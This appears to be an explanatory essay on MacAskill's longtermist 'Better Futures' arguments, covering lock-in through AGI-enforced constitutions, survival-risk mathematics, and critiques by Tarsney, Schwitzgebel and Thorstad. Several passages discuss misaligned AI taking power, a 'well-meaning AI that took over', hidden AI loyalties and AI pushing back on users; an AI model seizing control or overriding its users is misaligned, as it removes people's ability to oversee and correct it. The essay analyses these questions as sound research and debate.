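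A rough calculation makes this believable. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars. An hour of the Sun's output, divided equally among them, is about 7 × 10¹⁸ joules per star, enough to accelerate about 60 kilograms to 90% of the speed of light. This ignores losses and the fuel for braking, and assumes someone can capture the Sun's whole output. Capturing a thousandth of it would provide the same energy in six weeks.

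If star systems are easy to defend, the rule for allocating them could matter for as long as they last. Suppose one country has the most launch capacity, another the most money and a third the most people. If anyone may keep what they reach first, the country with the most launch capacity gets most of the stars. An auction favours the rich country, and an equal share for every person favours the populous one. Planned allocations like these last two could look fairer and still be a mistake, because the planners might be misguided about who deserves what. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the initial one.

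He adds that fixed borders alone would not be lock-in, since ideas can spread without territory changing hands. The essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* similarly argues that settlements no army could reach might still be endangered by harmful ideologies or misaligned AI transmitted at the speed of light.

Distance also makes it hard to keep a civilisation uniform. The far edge of the Milky Way's disc is about 130,000 light years away, so a government on Earth would wait about 260,000 years for a reply from a settlement there. Settlements left to themselves for that long could become very different from one another. This is a strong objection to a galactic empire run from one capital, but a weaker one if the founders send the same AGI-enforced constitution with every probe, since each settlement could then consult its own copy.

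Without such a device, the allocation might matter less than it seems. If every settlement's values drifted far enough, a kind founder's descendants might end up as likely to be cruel as a cruel founder's. The founders' descendants would still own the stars, but who had claimed them first would no longer make a predictable difference.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders might gain permanent control without setting out to rule forever. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can, with high probability, secure their power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine extends people's life expectancy faster than they age. The leaders could also expand what they control, perhaps protecting only their positions at first and locking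 in particular laws later.

A footnote gives the mathematics. Let *h*(*t*) be the rate at which a regime of age *t* falls. The probability that it survives to time *t* is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral adds up all the risk the regime has faced. If this total never passes some fixed limit, the regime has some chance of lasting forever. To keep the total under a limit, the risk has to decline faster than 1/*t*. If the total grows without limit, the regime will eventually fall, though it may take an extremely long time.

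Thirty terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on cover more than ten billion years. The results depend on how the risk in each term changes:

| Chance of falling in each term | Chance of completing 30 terms | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0 |
| 1% | 74% | 0 |
| 5% in the first term, then halving each term | 90% | about 90% |

In the top two rows, the risk per term is constant but the terms get longer, so the risk per year falls roughly as 1/*t*. That is slightly too slow to give a regime any chance of lasting forever, but its chance of lasting a very long time is still much better than under a constant yearly risk. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each decade would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

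Persistence in MacAskill's sense doesn't require permanence. With a 5% risk in each term, a regime could expect to complete terms totalling more than a fifth of the ten billion years.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a regime would manage to double its terms. Many rulers have used one period in power to prepare for the next and still fallen. Any reason to expect a different result has to come from the technologies and conditions that MacAskill describes. It also matters whether *h* measures the persistence of a government or of its values. A party could stay in office for a billion years while gradually abandoning everything its founders believed, and MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular government does.

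### If the risk never falls

Tarsney's model assumes the opposite. If someone puts the world into a better state, the benefit lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event", which either destroys the better state or would have brought it about anyway. For example, if someone saves civilisation from a catastrophe, a later catastrophe could destroy it, or another civilisation could have arisen in its place. These events arrive at a constant rate *r*, so the chance that the benefit survives to time *t* is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. This is MacAskill's formula with *h* held constant.

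Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work that provides about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how much the money achieves. If civilisation spreads through space, reducing existential risk does more good when *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years on average. If civilisation stays on Earth, *r* must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. The threshold for staying on Earth rises to about 0.006, or one event every 170 years, if the money reduces the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system comes to support 100 times as much value as today.

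An effect can pass this test without being persistent in MacAskill's sense. At a rate of 0.000135 a year, a difference has effectively no chance of surviving for a million years. The spending can still be worthwhile because so much could happen in the first hundred thousand years. Tarsney concludes that people should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions.

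Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly to make the case for longtermism harder to establish. The model also starts a thousand years from now, when any present "time of perils" may be over. By then MacAskill's rulers would be in their seventh term. With a 5% risk per term, their risk of losing power would be about 0.00008 a year, already below Tarsney's threshold for a spacefaring civilisation, and it would halve with each later term.

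Tarsney notes that uncertainty about a constant risk of collapse has much the same effect as a risk that declines over time. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year, or sturdy, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If it survives 10,000 years, it is almost certainly sturdy. At the outset, its chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 45%, but averaging the two yearly risks would put that chance close to zero.

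Tarsney nevertheless suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. That seems right for familiar reforms. It would not hold if AGI enforced whichever constitution was adopted, good or bad, because later generations could then neither undo a good constitution nor replace a bad one.

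### How soon this could happen

MacAskill's timing argument starts from forecasts of AGI. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. AI has advanced quickly since then, and that progress gives no reason to expect AGI later. The argument could also hold if AGI took much longer. On the same figures, if AGI has not arrived by 2045, it still has a 57% chance of arriving by 2100.

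The steps after AGI are less certain. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological and industrial growth. If the chance of such growth is 50% once AGI exists, the probability of both by 2100 is 45%. Someone would then have to gain enough control to shape the long run, and use it.

MacAskill expects people to try to make their power permanent. During an intelligence explosion, rulers would introduce surveillance against new dangers such as widely available bioweapons, and this surveillance would also protect their own positions. Longer lives would give them a selfish reason to keep power, because they would enjoy the benefits themselves, and their AI advisers could tell them how to keep it. Principled people would have a motive too. A liberal government might worry that it would one day lose power to fascists unless it entrenched itself, and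 a fascist government would have the same worry about liberals.

There is plenty of historical evidence of this motive. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. He also cites Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass. Her attempt failed badly, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. Rivals that each want permanent control may also prevent one another from getting it, unless one is far ahead or they agree to divide control.

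The "point of no return" could come before the technology for permanent control exists, and MacAskill thinks lock-in escape velocity may already be achievable. He suggests that the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have achieved something like it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years while gaining power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, the founders will have steered the very long-run future in a direction they would have liked.

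The example shows how a document that could not enforce itself might last until something could enforce it. But it is a selected case, since most constitutions are not candidates for this kind of influence. The founders' success would also depend on America winning a contest that none of them could have foreseen, and on the winners still wanting liberal institutions when they no longer needed anyone's consent.

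## Whether the effects can be predicted, and what follows for priorities

Even an effect that lasts a billion years is no use to a longtermist if nobody can predict whether it will be good or bad. MacAskill's third condition rules out such effects, and he has doubts about how much anyone can predictably improve the future. That is why he says only that work on Flourishing is roughly as important as work on Surviving, although he thinks far more is at stake in Flourishing (*Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill 2025).

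### What a one-third fall in variance means

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects most of the one-third fall in the variance of the future's value to come from events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. He gives no derivation, so the figure is a personal judgement.

Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and each has a 50% chance. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the good outcome, so it starts at 0.25. For it to fall by a third, to about 0.167, the chance of a good future must move to about 79% or about 21%. This century's events would therefore typically turn even odds into odds of nearly four to one for or against a good future.

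If we should expect the variance in how well the future goes to fall this century, then events this century must be able to change the future's expected value. One reader of the series accepted that events might narrow the range of possible futures, but suspected that this would hardly affect expected value. By the law of total variance, however, the average fall in variance equals the variance of the expected values that people could later arrive at. In the example, the chance of a good future moves by 29 percentage points, and 0.29² is about 0.083, which equals the one-third of the variance that was lost.

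It is also plausible that extinction would account for little of the fall. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of one worth almost nothing. The overall chance of the best future is then 8%. Learning that humanity had survived would raise it only to 10%, and resolving whether humanity survives would remove only about 2% of the variance in the future's value. But this depends on surviving futures differing enormously in value. If they were all worth about 10% of the best, almost all the variance would come from whether humanity survives.

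None of this shows that anyone can tell which actions help. If the weather decided a war between two future superpowers, the result might move the chance of a good future from 50% to 79%, but nobody would have foreseen it. Even someone who could choose the winner might not know which victory would be better. The same reader raised this problem about immortality. It would certainly shape the future, but it might make people wiser because they would have longer to learn from their mistakes.

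### A case for nuclear war

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably expect a present action to do a non-negligible amount of good a billion years from now. To show how easily people can invent long-term justifications, he makes a deliberately absurd case for starting a nuclear war.

Suppose the war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone. If it didn't, the frightened survivors would take existential risk more seriously for 10,000 years, lowering it from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years would be 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%. Without the war it would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%.

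The war improves the chance of survival if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points a century. Nobody has evidence that precise about how survivors would behave. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects a great catastrophe to leave people less cooperative and trusting. If that raised the risk to 2.1% a century, the chance of survival after a war would be only 11.4%.

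Schwitzgebel also sketches a case for humanity dying out peacefully. If people are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years anyway, and would wreck the planet in the process, dying out sooner would give dolphins and other animals a better billion years. He endorses neither conclusion. He argues that people have no good way to evaluate such stories and tend to believe the ones they like. He thinks people should either treat the good and bad possibilities as exactly balanced or stop using expected values for periods this long. Nearly even odds would not be enough for his argument, because with trillions of lives at stake, a 50.1% chance of doing good would justify acting.

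This is a strong objection to actions that would do good only through a long series of reactions, such as a war that makes people more cautious. It has less force when the thing that lasts is itself good or bad. If AGIs will enforce either a constitution that permits torture or one that forbids it, we can tell which is worse without forecasting a million years of history. Unknown side effects could favour either constitution, but unless there is reason to expect them to favour the one that permits torture, they cancel out and the known difference remains. Schwitzgebel does suggest one predictable side effect, that a very rigid world government might be more likely to perish because it could not adapt to new problems. That counts against permanent constitutions in general, but much less against choosing the kinder of two.

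His other argument concerns the size of an action's long-run effects, which depends on how long they last. If a good effect has a 50% chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in a number with a million zeros. He also considers more optimistic assumptions, under which humanity has a 1% chance of nearly eliminating existential risk and locking in good values. If it succeeds, the chance of losing the benefit is only 1% per million years, but the benefit still has just a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

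As in Tarsney's model, the risk here never falls. If it started at 1% and halved every million years, the benefit would have a 98% chance of lasting. But Schwitzgebel has another reason for pessimism. He notes that one vote among ten million has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election. He argues that one action must have a far smaller chance of producing a trillion extra good lives after a billion years, because everyone born in between can influence that future more directly.

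AGI-enforced institutions would weaken this comparison, since they could prevent people born later from making the decision. But the comparison is still a serious problem for anyone deciding where to donate, because choices made this century might determine a great deal even if any one donor has almost no chance of influencing the outcome.

### Three ways for long-term value to disappear

Thorstad (2023), in *The scope of longtermism*, identifies three features of decisions that make long-term effects less important than longtermists suppose: rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness. Thorstad uses "washing out" more narrowly than MacAskill does, to mean only that possible benefits and harms cancel each other out.

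Rapid diminution means that the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Thorstad's example is an action whose possible long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is too small to matter. In support, Thorstad cites economists' research on how long the effects of historical events last. Half a century after the United States bombed Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Apparent exceptions, such as lasting damage to social trust from the African slave trade, are rare and often disputed.

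Washing out can occur even when effects are large and permanent. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or the founder's main opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse.

Thorstad uses a simple model to show how much weight a noisy forecast deserves. Before making a forecast, someone considers benefits and harms equally likely, with variance σ²_U. The forecast equals the true value plus random error with variance σ²_ε. The best estimate of the true value is then the forecast multiplied by

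D = 1 / (1 + σ²_ε/σ²_U)

If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, *D* is 1/100, and a forecast of 1,000 units of good should count as 10. An enormous forecast still has some weight after this discount. But forecasts may get much noisier over longer periods. Researchers have checked predictions over 20 or 30 years, with mixed results, and Thorstad knows of no such studies over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields.

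Option unawareness means that the best action may be one that nobody has thought of. For example, treating 17 particular children against blindness, on exactly the right days, might put the world on a better course. Even if someone could in principle work this out from existing evidence, a donor choosing among half a dozen charities would not think of it.

Thorstad accepts that longtermist reasoning may be sound where all three problems are absent, and gives the Space Guard Survey as an example. The survey found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. In this case, extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew what it could fund. In other cases, Thorstad thinks longtermists must show that the problems are absent or that their conclusion survives them.

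MacAskill's mechanisms are an answer to rapid diminution. People were free to rebuild the bombed cities, but they might not be free to replace an institution defended by a loyal AGI army. His proposed actions reduce option unawareness, but washing out is harder to address. Thorstad points out that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, but may have helped a company that goes on to build dangerous systems.

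### The argument from AI takeover

MacAskill replies that many longtermists who distrust this kind of prediction already make it. Much of their work aims to prevent misaligned AI from taking power. But an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long-run future must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and that belief does not follow from preferring some civilisation to none.

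MacAskill sees no strong reason why people could be justified in making that comparison but not in judging, for example, whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. One possible reason is that human futures may resemble one another much more than they resemble a future run by AI. He replies that human futures probably also differ dramatically in value, because small moral mistakes could lose most of the value a future could have. If he is right, the stakes are high in both comparisons. It could still be much harder to tell which human future is better, since American and Chinese leaders have more in common with each other than either group has with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

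The reply therefore applies to people who prioritise preventing AI takeover for the sake of the long term. They can no longer dismiss all attempts to improve human futures on principle, and have to assess each one. The reply does not apply to someone like Schwitzgebel, who can consistently doubt every judgement about long-term effects, or to people who want to prevent AI takeover because it might kill everyone now alive.

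Dictatorship is MacAskill's clearest example of a predictably bad outcome. He expects people who seek power to be crueller than average, so he thinks a dictator would be more likely than an average person to do something terrible, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of compromise between people with different moral views. If one group mainly wanted to protect nature on Earth and another wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy people, a deal could give both nearly everything they wanted, but a dictator who cared about neither goal would have no reason to make it.

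One of MacAskill's own arguments supports the opposite conclusion. If a great future requires getting five separate things right, and independent groups each have a 50% chance of getting one of them right, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. A single ruler with a 40% chance of getting everything right would be much more likely to succeed, despite being less reliable on each. Forethought's essay accepts this reasoning but lists reasons to be wary of acting on it, including that people who seek power for good ends may misuse it or misjudge who deserves it. The argument supports only a ruler who is quite likely to be wise, and MacAskill expects that the people who become dictators will not be.

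### How much better futures might be worth

In MacAskill's example, Flourishing is 36 times larger in scale than Surviving, but this doesn't account for how much progress anyone can make on either. If a sum of money could remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe, the same sum would need to remove only about 0.03% of the shortfall in the future's quality to do as much good.

The ratio varies widely with the assumptions, as the figures in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) and MacAskill's own example show:

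| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Scale of the quality problem relative to the survival problem |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than these figures imply, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible future, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If humanity survives, the future is worth 10% on average across the two worlds. But someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average.

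The authors estimate that Flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale than Surviving. They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. Taken literally, the numbers would make Flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more important at the margin, which is much more than the authors claim. They evidently don't trust the numbers that much, and they say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability.

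They argue that problems which seem at all tractable rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100, and that work on AI takeover also looked nearly hopeless a decade ago. But the first argument does not apply to problems that nobody has any idea how to attack, and a sceptic like Schwitzgebel thinks the billion-year future is one of them.

### What MacAskill proposes

MacAskill offers his proposals as ideas for further study, and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful. One group of proposals aims to prevent autocracy. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company's product controls the army. Tests could check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security could limit what even a company's senior executives can make its models do.

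MacAskill suggests delaying large claims to resources in space until people have agreed on how to divide them. A new law or treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or set limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks that without such rules, whoever seizes resources first is reasonably likely to keep them.

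He also wants more work on what values AIs should have. An AI adviser with good moral character might improve its users' decisions, and a well-meaning AI that took over might still leave people a flourishing society on Earth. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said early choices about AI character could persist because users form expectations. Users already accept that chatbots refuse some requests, but people who come to see AI as a tool, like a hammer, may object when it starts to push back. If almost all future beings are digital, deciding that companies own them outright could affect more lives than any other decision, but giving AIs too many rights too early could make them harder to control.

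Finally, MacAskill hopes to improve how people make decisions together. Voting systems could record more than each voter's favourite candidate, and AI could help people check facts, forecast the results of policies and negotiate. Donors could pay for large amounts of AI research on long-term strategy as soon as it is good enough. Such projects are appealing because they don't require anyone to know now what the best future looks like.

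### Whether to act early

The reader who raised the point about immortality also worried that space treaties written now might be worse than ones superintelligent AI could help write later. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* partly agrees. It says capable AI will give more attention to problems that arise late in an intelligence explosion, so early work on them is more likely to be irrelevant or to have unforeseen consequences. It still argues that the expected value of early work can be very high even after a 90% discount. That is true if the discounted effect is still positive, but a bad treaty could do harm.

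Rules that expire are a better answer. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Temporary rules would let people apply what they had learned since the rules were made, though renewal might come when one country could dictate the terms.

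In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers to question Moorhouse about the series. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold. Treaties that are unlikely to last are less likely to make a mistake permanent, but they are also a less promising way to influence the distant future. Moorhouse still thought space was worth studying, partly because expansion might take decades instead of centuries and because governments can influence it in other ways.

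Another exchange in the thread concerned when to pause AI development. One participant wanted a pause now, because opportunities to improve the future may disappear early in the transition to advanced AI. Someone replied that they tentatively preferred an international pause in two years, when help from AI might make time during the pause about ten times as useful. Waiting makes sense only if the opportunities still exist in two years and people are able to pause then.

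Moorhouse was not confident that present actions could have effects lasting millions of years, but found it plausible enough to influence priorities. Moorhouse added that longtermism is rarely decisive in choosing among Forethought's topics, because most of them could matter enormously within people's lifetimes. Schwitzgebel would ignore the billion-year future, but he reaches a similar practical conclusion, supporting much of what longtermists recommend because it looks good over the next thousand years.

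Many actions also serve both of MacAskill's aims. In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user objected to a public debate on such questions partly because few interventions predictably help with only survival or only quality. Preventing an AI-enabled coup might help with both. But the aims can conflict. An AI that only follows instructions may be less likely to take over, since it has no goals of its own, but it would also help a dictator. A single international project to build superintelligence might be more careful than several competing ones, but it would put more power in one place.
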